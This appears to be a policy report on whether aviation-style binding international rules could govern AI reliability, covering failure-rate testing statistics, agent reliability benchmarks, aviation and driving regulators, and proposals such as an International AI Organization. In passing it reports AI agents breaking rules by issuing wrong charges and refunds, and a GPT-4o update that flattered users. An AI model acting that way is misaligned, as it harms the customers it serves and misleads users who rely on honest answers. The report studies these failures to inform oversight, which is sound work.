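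Regulators have also approved software that they could not fully verify. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting this about the Airbus A320, which the authority had certified. AI rules could therefore be as strict as aviation's without requiring a proven failure rate.

### How much testing would prove a target?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). If a tester sees no failures in *n* hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

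e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. ICAO's accident figures for 2025 imply about 39 million scheduled departures. At that pace, if each flight lasted two hours, the world's airlines would need almost forty years to fly three billion hours.

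*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined ways around the long testing times needed to demonstrate very low failure rates. Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies would still run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

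Engineers can also repair each fault they find and predict future reliability from the trend. In one program, repairs reduced the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *t* hours without a failure should put the chance that the system will last another *t* hours at 50%. A good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence. If a company's first ten systems all met a target, the same reasoning still leaves a one in twelve chance that the eleventh will not.

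Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process test inputs quickly. If a system handles one input a day in use but can process ten a second, a tester could check it against the one-in-a-billion target in little more than a year. Some AI products fit this exception. For example, a program that assesses mortgage applications may receive only a few a day at each bank, but a tester could give it thousands overnight.

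But somebody has to know the right answers. If an expert needs five minutes to check each one, the work grows as follows:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Cases needed without a failure | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 250 million hours |

With about a year and a half of one pharmacist's work, a health ministry could check that a product misses a dangerous drug interaction in fewer than one prescription in 10,000. It could not check a limit of one in a billion this way. Numerical limits are therefore practical for errors that are fairly common and each do limited harm, and where a person or another safeguard can catch some of them. They are much less practical for rare disasters.

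Ashmore (2014), writing at Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. A company that only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement was possible.

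### Shared faults and changing systems

The 3/*n* formula treats every hour of testing as a separate trial. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model for 30 days without a failure. If each hospital-day counts as a separate trial, those 30,000 hospital-days give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 10,000 per hospital-day. But the extra hospitals provide almost no evidence about a bad update that would affect all of them on the same day. For that kind of failure, the test covers only 30 days, and the upper bound is one in ten per day.

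Backup systems are also less safe than they look if their failures are correlated. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failure, and a tester who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

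Changing conditions also weaken the calculation. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody has a good way to translate results between environments. For AI, the environment includes the instructions and tools around the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and the technician follows it, although no single part of the system appears to have failed.

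Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence holds only while the definition of failure and the operating conditions stay materially the same, and that if the model, its instructions or its tools change, anything the change may affect must be tested again. This would severely limit what a developer could prove about a model that it replaces every month. Even if 1,000 customers ran each version day and night without a failure, the developer could conclude only that it fails less than about once in 240,000 hours.

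Popular AI services accumulate experience much faster than aircraft. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had asked one question a week, ChatGPT would have answered three billion questions in six weeks. But by then the public would have received any dangerous answers, and the developer learns about them only if users recognise and report the mistakes.

### What AI tests measured in 2026

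Many AI tests measure what a model can do rather than how reliably it does it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This figure is useful for tracking progress, but a regulator of power grids or hospitals needs to know what a model can do at much higher success rates.

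As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a time horizon of 24 hours and the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. It would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. Real failures don't follow this simple pattern, so the calculation isn't a sound way to convert a time horizon into a safety limit.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested dependability more directly. Their team at Princeton includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They defined 12 measures in four groups:

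- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does.

One measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores 0.36. Because a consistent agent may not be accurate, a regulator would need to look at both consistency and accuracy.

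The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service and general assistant tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on customer service tasks and hardly any on more open-ended ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

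These results show that it is risky to infer reliability from accuracy, but they contain little information about rare failures. The customer service test had 26 usable tasks with five attempts at each, or 130 trials. Even an agent that passed all of them could have a failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent by the 3/*n* formula. The true limit would be higher, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent.

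Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can prove. The customer service test originally had 50 airline tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them. If even 1 per cent of a test's answers are wrong, an inspector can't use it to confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand without checking every apparent failure by hand.

Two inspectors could also reach different results on the same system. Suppose a rule requires 90 per cent success and a system's true rate is 92 per cent. If each inspector draws 100 random cases, they will disagree 29 per cent of the time about whether the system passes. With 1,000 cases each, that falls to about 2 per cent. An international rule would therefore have to specify how many cases to use, how to choose them, how many attempts to make, and how much the wording may vary.

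A binding rule would also have to define failure. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and would count a referral to a person as a success if the system recognised that it lacked support for an answer. These aims are sensible, but a system that referred every case would never fail under this definition, so a regulator would need to limit referrals as well as errors.

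Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Better tests would not settle, for example, how many wrong diagnoses a country should accept in return for faster diagnosis. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that their products are safe enough. AI developers mostly manage risk under voluntary commitments.

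### How aviation regulators approach machine learning

Machine learning does not fit aviation's usual method for approving software. Engineers can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to requirements that people wrote, but a learned model's behaviour comes largely from its training data. Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, wrote in *Concept Paper* in 2024 that existing development assurance methods are not adapted to learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* likewise says that regulators cannot rely on traditional design assurance for such systems.

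The European approach starts with general guidance. EASA (2026) sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

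EASA asks an applicant what the system will do, within what limits, and what people should not use it for. The applicant must show that the training data represent those conditions and explain how it will monitor the system in service. The amount of evidence depends on the risk. If people fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal will apply this general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that, by September 2026, EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments. In June 2026, EASA released a separate draft of its non-binding guidance, which extends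 to Level 3 and to models that learn by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

In the United States, the FAA has started with particular uses of AI and is proceeding incrementally, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The record of a frozen model can apply to every copy. If each aircraft's model kept learning, the copies would diverge, and investigators could no longer assume that a fault in one was present in the others.

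Most chatbots and AI agents fall between these two categories. Their developers usually freeze each model but replace it often, and an agent may also store memories that affect its later behavior. Pan and colleagues suggest treating every lasting change that a system makes to itself as a new version, which engineers must test again. The principle is sound, but it would be very expensive to follow for a system that changed itself every hour.

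Regulators have so far concentrated on uses that leave people in charge. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would allow it, in 2025, to certify a system that assists a human operator. Companies are also developing AI for maintenance, safety analysis and drones. One cockpit system shown at EASA's 2026 conference compares options for the crew, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050, though AI has advanced a great deal since then.

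The aviation industry's technical standard for machine learning is also taking a long time. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set up a joint committee to write it, and they were aiming to publish in June 2026. A US government-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. If specialists need seven years to agree on a standard for aircraft, an equally detailed one for all AI would probably take longer.

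### Can a rule cover a system with no fixed purpose?

Critics who accept aviation's methods can still object that a general-purpose model is a different kind of product. A flight-control computer has a defined job, so engineers can say when it has failed. A model that writes poems, checks contracts and answers medical questions has no single job, so its developer can't list all the conditions it will meet. Failure is also harder to define, because a poem that contains false statements may be exactly what the user wanted.

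Aviation partly supports this objection. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay about EASA's latest draft, says that the agency considers only AI for specific jobs. It quotes EASA's view that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". But the draft allows a product with a specific job to include an off-the-shelf large language model, which has no fixed purpose, if the consequences of failure are limited and the applicant carefully evaluates the model for that job.

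Reliability rules could apply to particular uses of AI instead of to models. For example, a regulator could require a tool that lists patients' medicines to omit no more than one medicine in 10,000. The requirement would cover only adult patients and named languages, and inspectors could test whether the tool met it. The same model might also write advertisements, with no reliability requirement.

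Regulating by use divides responsibility for a shared fault. A hospital regulator and a bank regulator may each approve a product without learning that both products contain the same model, unless the makers have to name the model in a file such as a risk manifest. Developers could also label a chatbot unsuitable for medical advice while knowing that many people use it for that. Medicines have a similar problem, because doctors can prescribe a drug for conditions that regulators haven't approved it to treat.

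A rule could also require a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer could explain how its system might fail, what would limit the damage, and which changes would require new tests. The developer could include failure rates where it can measure them and other evidence where it can't, which would partly meet Ashmore's concern.

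A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody examines critically. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although its safety case was supposed to have identified such dangers. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI regulator would need staff who could challenge a developer's argument, and countries already short of aviation inspectors would find it hard to find such staff.

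Incident reports can reveal failures that neither the developer nor the regulator expected, but on their own they don't show which system is less reliable. If one model has 50 reported failures and another has ten, the first may have a hundred times as many users. Pan and colleagues therefore decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports that lack usage figures. They suggest that registries publish the number of systems in use, the hours they run or the number of times they call other software. ICAO can publish an accident rate because airlines already report departures as well as accidents.

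Rules could also cover how developers release updates. A developer might have to give a new version to 1 per cent of users first, keep the old version available, and wait for a set period before releasing it more widely. By the 3/*n* formula, a developer needs about 900,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 300,000. A service with 100 million requests a day would reach that number within a day by sending 1 per cent of them to the new version.

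An inspector could use the developer's records to check the release schedule, much as port inspectors check a tanker's equipment, without having to define a correct answer to every question. But a gradual release exposes only the faults that someone is looking for, and OpenAI still launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users after a small trial. A fixed waiting period would also delay urgent security fixes, so the rule would need an emergency exception, and developers would have to justify each use of it afterwards.

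## What would binding AI rules on this model contain, and how close are states to them?

A rule about how developers release updates protects people abroad only if the developer's own government enforces it or other governments block products that break it. Trager and colleagues combined both methods in their 2023 plan for an International AI Organization.

### The International AI Organization

The organisation would set minimum standards and check national regulators, while governments would inspect their own companies and control trade. The plan has four basic parts and two optional ones:

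1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, each country would license large AI models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A model would count as large if its training took more than 10²⁴ calculations.
2. Auditors check whether each country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them.
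3. The organisation certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
5. As an option, certified countries also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.
6. As a further option, a country keeps its certificate only if its own law contains these trade restrictions.

In an imaginary country, Norland, the largest AI company sells hospitals a model that summarises patients' records. Norland has a good AI law, but its regulator has a dozen staff and has never inspected a data centre. The auditors conclude that Norland can't enforce its law, so the country gets no certificate. Hospitals in certified countries then have to stop buying the model. If the members have also adopted export controls, Norland's data centres can't buy new chips from any of them, because members agree not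 to fill an order that another member has refused.

Norland can hire and train more inspectors, or it can ask the International AI Organization to inspect its companies directly. Trager and colleagues propose this service for countries that can't afford a full regulator. Norland would still have to punish violations itself. Other countries might help too, as they do in aviation. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there. Once Norland passes a new audit, its company can sell abroad again.

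The auditors assess Norland's oversight and don't check whether its model works. If they find the oversight weak, hospitals abroad would lose the model even if it were the most reliable in the world, just as the FAA restricts well-run airlines from a country with weak oversight. This is harder to defend if a foreign hospital regulator could test the model itself, but reasonable if foreign regulators can't, because the competence of Norland's regulator is then the best available evidence that the model is safe.

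### Would other countries enforce the ban?

Sudland, a certified neighbour, may want to keep buying Norland's model and leave other countries to bear the cost of the ban. The sixth part of the plan is meant to prevent this. If Sudland ignores the ban, it loses its own certificate and all its AI trade with the other certified countries.

| Uncertified country | Sudland's loss if it enforces the ban | Sudland's loss if it ignores the ban |
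|---|---|---|
| Norland, which accounts for 5 of Sudland's trade | 5 | 95 |
| A leading AI power, which accounts for 60 | 60 | 40 |

Sudland would therefore give up Norland's AI but not the leading power's. If other members had similar trade, they would make the same choice, and the certificate would soon be worth very little. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

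The threat of exclusion can work against smaller countries even without a treaty. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They add that the Task Force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure, so these figures are better evidence that countries will change their laws than that the laws reduce money laundering.

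The United States and China develop most of the leading models, so few countries could exclude either without harming themselves. The plan includes ways to make membership more attractive to them. The countries with the most advanced AI could have reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would inspect their own companies, which would keep most trade secrets away from foreign officials. But Trager and colleagues warn that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons, and that some governments might use the organisation to learn what their rivals' companies can do.

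These concessions would help bring in the United States and China, but they wouldn't make it easier to fail either country in an audit. If the organisation could never refuse either country a certificate, the certificates would be poor evidence about their regulators.

Governments can exclude one of a powerful country's products much more easily than they can exclude all of them. In March 2019 China and dozens of other states grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without banning other American aircraft or judging the American regulatory system as a whole. A rule that let governments suspend a faulty version of an AI model would likewise be easier to use against a large state than one covering everything its companies made.

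### Where could a government refuse entry to AI?

Aviation and shipping rules depend on places where officials can turn an aircraft or ship away. For an online AI service, the nearest equivalents are the companies through which a developer reaches its users, such as app stores, cloud providers and internet providers.

Italy has tried this twice. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the model behind the app remained available, because DeepSeek had published it for anyone to download and American cloud companies were already offering it from their own servers.

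Cloud providers could check much more than they do now. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems while they are running, and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. The paper rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models, so a government that wanted to hide which model its agencies used probably could. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy.

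Downloadable models are the largest gap, because people can copy them, run them on their own computers, and retrain them to remove the built-in controls.

This gap matters less for accidents than for misuse. A ban meant to stop terrorists fails if they get a single copy of the model. A correlated accident involves many users, and the most dangerous accidents would involve hospitals, banks and power companies, which already need a licence to operate. A regulator can ask them which model they use, whether rented or downloaded, and punish them for lying.

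The hospital's licence is therefore the best substitute for the airport, but a government can use it without a treaty. The government lacks information about foreign models and their failures, so an agreement based on accidents would add more by supplying that information than by adding another import ban.

### Would the import bans be legal?

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the bans could comply with WTO rules, which let governments restrict trade to protect life and health if the restriction is necessary and does not discriminate arbitrarily. To assess necessity, WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass if they are effective, especially if they follow an agreed international standard.

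Showing that no less restrictive alternative exists could be harder than they suggest. South Korea once made small shops choose between selling imported and Korean beef, to stop them from passing off one as the other. In 2000 the WTO's Appellate Body found this unnecessary, because Korea fought similar fraud in other products with ordinary inspections and fines. By the same reasoning, a country that lets its own companies sell medical AI after a product test would struggle to justify refusing that test to a company from Norland.

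The supply-chain ban is weaker still. Banning chairs because their maker used an uncertified model to schedule deliveries might put pressure on Norland's government, but it would not protect the people who use the chairs.

WTO law also has an exception for a state's essential security interests, which is the more natural defence for controls on chip exports. It would be a weak defence for a ban on unreliable office software. In a 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel found that governments do not have unlimited discretion to decide when the exception applies.

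### Which rules would accidents alone justify?

An agreement based only on accidents could leave out most of these trade restrictions. It would need duties that help people find a fault, limit its spread and remove it.

The case for a binding rule is strongest for incident reporting. A developer that learned of a serious failure would have to tell its national regulator, which would pass the report to every country where people use the same version. Without this duty, a developer may keep quiet because a report can drive away customers and invite lawsuits, while much of the harm from its silence falls on users abroad. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. But the EU has postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules, and the duty does not include telling authorities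 outside the EU, such as a health ministry in Brazil or Kenya.

Some incidents would also need an independent investigation. The country where the harm occurred could lead it and the developer's country could take part, as happens after an air crash. Investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and what it produced, so developers and users would have to keep records of this. Small countries could borrow investigators from a neighbour or a regional body, as ICAO's rules already allow for air crashes. An AI investigation would be harder to start than an aviation one because an airliner crash is obvious, whereas a hospital may not notice that a model has been suggesting slightly wrong doses for months.

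A rule on staged updates could catch more faults if it were international. Under a national rule, a developer could release each new version first to customers in its own country, where a fault that occurs only in Portuguese or Swahili might never appear. An international rule could require the first users to include speakers of every language in which the developer sells the product for medical or other critical work.

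A recall rule would oblige developers to keep a safe earlier version and a list of the organisations using each version. The developer's regulator would announce the fault, and other regulators would decide what to require, much as EASA and the FAA did for the Airbus A320. For a downloaded model, the developer could only publish a warning, and national regulators would have to order hospitals and banks to stop using it. A recall can also cause failures because it makes many organisations change their systems at once, as the rush to install security fixes did before the National Security Agency's outage. For less urgent faults, regulators may need to stagger the recall as well.

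Finally, regulators would need to know how many important services depend on the same model or data centre. A health ministry might approve 30 products from 30 suppliers without realising that 24 of the products use the same model. If each product had a risk manifest, the ministry could count those that share a model and require some hospitals to keep a backup that uses a different one. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, report that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has warned G20 finance ministers about such dependence. Bailey was concerned that an attacker could exploit one weakness in many institutions, but the count would also help with accidents.

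Much of the International AI Organization plan needs a different justification. Refusing to sell chips to Norland would not make its hospital software more reliable, and might leave its hospitals with older, less accurate models. Export controls make more sense as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users, or to slow the development of AI that people may be unable to control. The same is true of rules to protect models from theft and tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

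Licensing models by the amount of computation used to train them is also poorly suited to addressing accidents. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the figure that Trager and colleagues gave as an example. *Beyond Training* points out that such thresholds ignore what happens after training. For correlated accidents, a better trigger for licensing would be the number of hospitals or power companies that depend on a model.

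### What are existing bodies already doing?

States could add AI rules to the treaties they already have for cars, ships and aircraft. In 2026 they made more progress this way than towards any general AI treaty.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, 1958 agreement | Parties can object until the end of January 2027 | Not yet, but it will bind those that accept it |
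| Automated driving, 1998 agreement | Adopted in June 2026 | Only to consider it under their own procedures |
| Autonomous cargo ships | In effect since 1 July 2026 | No, but a mandatory version is due in 2032 |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Main operating standards applicable since 26 November 2026 | Yes, unless a state notifies ICAO of a difference |

The driving rules come closest to the agreement that the argument from aviation calls for. They cover cars that drive without human help, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in use, report on their performance, and fit a device that records safety data.

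Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains how a manufacturer would show that a car is safe enough. The manufacturer first defines where the system may drive, including the types of road, speeds and weather, then tests it in simulations, on a track and on public roads, and presents the results in a safety case. The negotiators wrote this AI safety rule without a numerical reliability target, such as a maximum crash rate, but regulators in different countries may disagree about what counts as an "unreasonable risk".

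States adopted the same requirements under two agreements because they approve cars in different ways. The 1958 agreement has 62 parties, and a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period for objections on 30 July. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the parties, meaning at least 13, object. Otherwise it will bind all parties except those that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. This is another form of the tacit acceptance that the IMO uses.

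The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. They voted for the rules, but each decides how much of them to adopt into its own law. According to Sidley, the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. The Chinese delegate said that China's national rules build on the draft and add more detail, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

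The stated reasons for the driving rules are to prevent accidents and to make regulations compatible across countries. Governments wanted assurance that the cars were safe, and manufacturers feared that a car designed for one market would be shut out of others. Negotiators didn't have to agree on whether AI might one day escape human control. But the negotiations still took about ten years, and they covered a product with a single function that regulators already knew how to ban from the roads.

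Shipping is moving more slowly. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes a code for cargo ships that people control remotely or that can act without human intervention. The master remains responsible for the ship, even from an office on land. Governments can try the code voluntarily before it becomes mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt the mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says the IMO began studying the subject in 2018, so the binding rule would have taken about 14 years. The trial period should improve the rules, but most of the AI systems tested will probably be outdated when the rules take effect.

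ICAO's rules are binding but have less to do with AI, because they cover aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground. In 2024 ICAO announced that it had agreed the three main requirements for international flights: a remote pilot's licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator's certificate. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ICAO was still working on how these aircraft should detect and avoid others and how to fit them into air traffic control. ICAO's lawyers are also studying how the Chicago Convention applies when nobody on board is flying the aircraft. Article 8 of the convention already requires a pilotless aircraft to get special permission from each state it flies over, so states can refuse them entry while they work on the details.

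These bodies already have members, inspectors and a way to refuse entry, which a new AI organisation would have to establish. But none of them covers hospital software or chatbots, and regulating AI by use still divides responsibility for a fault in a shared model among regulators. States could partly fix this by having every sector's regulator record the underlying model in the same way and share incident reports, which would take much less work than creating a new regulator for all AI.

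### Could companies do it themselves?

Companies in dangerous industries sometimes check each other. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that AI companies could use their expertise in the same way. They make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several leading AI developers, and two to national regulators. Trager is also the lead author of the International AI Organization plan, which is compatible with this approach.

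American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff inspect members' plants and share what they learn. The companies cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and because a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing a disaster at a competitor.

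But the nuclear group was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group's voluntary inspections found problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but years of criticism had little effect. The plant's owner made major changes only after the commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

Industry groups could start sharing AI incident reports long before states agreed on a treaty, and companies may be franker with each other than with a government. But a developer can refuse to join, and foreign hospitals and patients would have no right to see what the members learn. A binding rule could address only those two problems and leave much of the technical work to the companies.

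### Where do governments stand in late 2026?

States have not created anything like the International AI Organization. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, and Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Most current international proposals are voluntary, and several are justified by concerns other than accidents.

| Initiative | Does it bind states? | Main stated reasons |
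|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | No | Human rights, safety and fair access to AI |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | No, it is still a proposal | Loss of control |
| US support for the UN driving rules | Only as far as US law adopts them | Accidents and interoperability |
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | No, it is still a proposal | Development and safety, including loss of control |
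| EU AI Act | Yes, but only EU members | Safety, fundamental rights and a single market |

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Finlay, who co-led its work on safe AI with Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part. The two want new systems tested independently before release, and incidents monitored and reported afterwards. They also ask the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing voluntary frameworks. The baseline would not bind anyone by itself.

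The UN's scientific panel presented its preliminary report at the same meeting. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report gave evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Some of these harms could come from faulty systems, but many involve people using AI to hurt or control others. The evidence may therefore lead governments towards a broader agreement than the argument from aviation supports.

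Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach an agreement it calls the Manchester Compact. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham says its core principle should be that humans always keep control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. The compact would also cover incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Governments that doubt AI will escape control could still support those two measures to reduce accidents. G20 agreements are normally political commitments, so turning the compact into a treaty would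 take a further step.

The United States has resisted general AI institutions but supported some technical rules. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In January 2026 an American delegate said that the country was proud of its work on the UN driving rules, and in June the United States voted for them. It took a similar approach to telecommunications, accepting the radio treaty but refusing to sign the broader one at Dubai in 2012.

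China prefers a framework centred on the UN. The 2025 report from the World Internet Conference describes Chinese initiatives that aim to balance development with safety and to address the loss of control over AI. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The same report criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate. It comes from a conference organisation rather than the Chinese government, but it suggests that Beijing might object strongly to the optional chip controls in the International AI Organization plan. If accidents were the only concern, negotiators would not need those controls and could drop them.

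The EU is the most willing of the three to make AI rules binding. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, although their governments had no vote on it. The EU also negotiates the driving rules on behalf of its members. According to a Council of the EU paper, it does so because it has already legislated extensively on the subject, and the 1958 agreement is valuable because it harmonises vehicle standards between countries.
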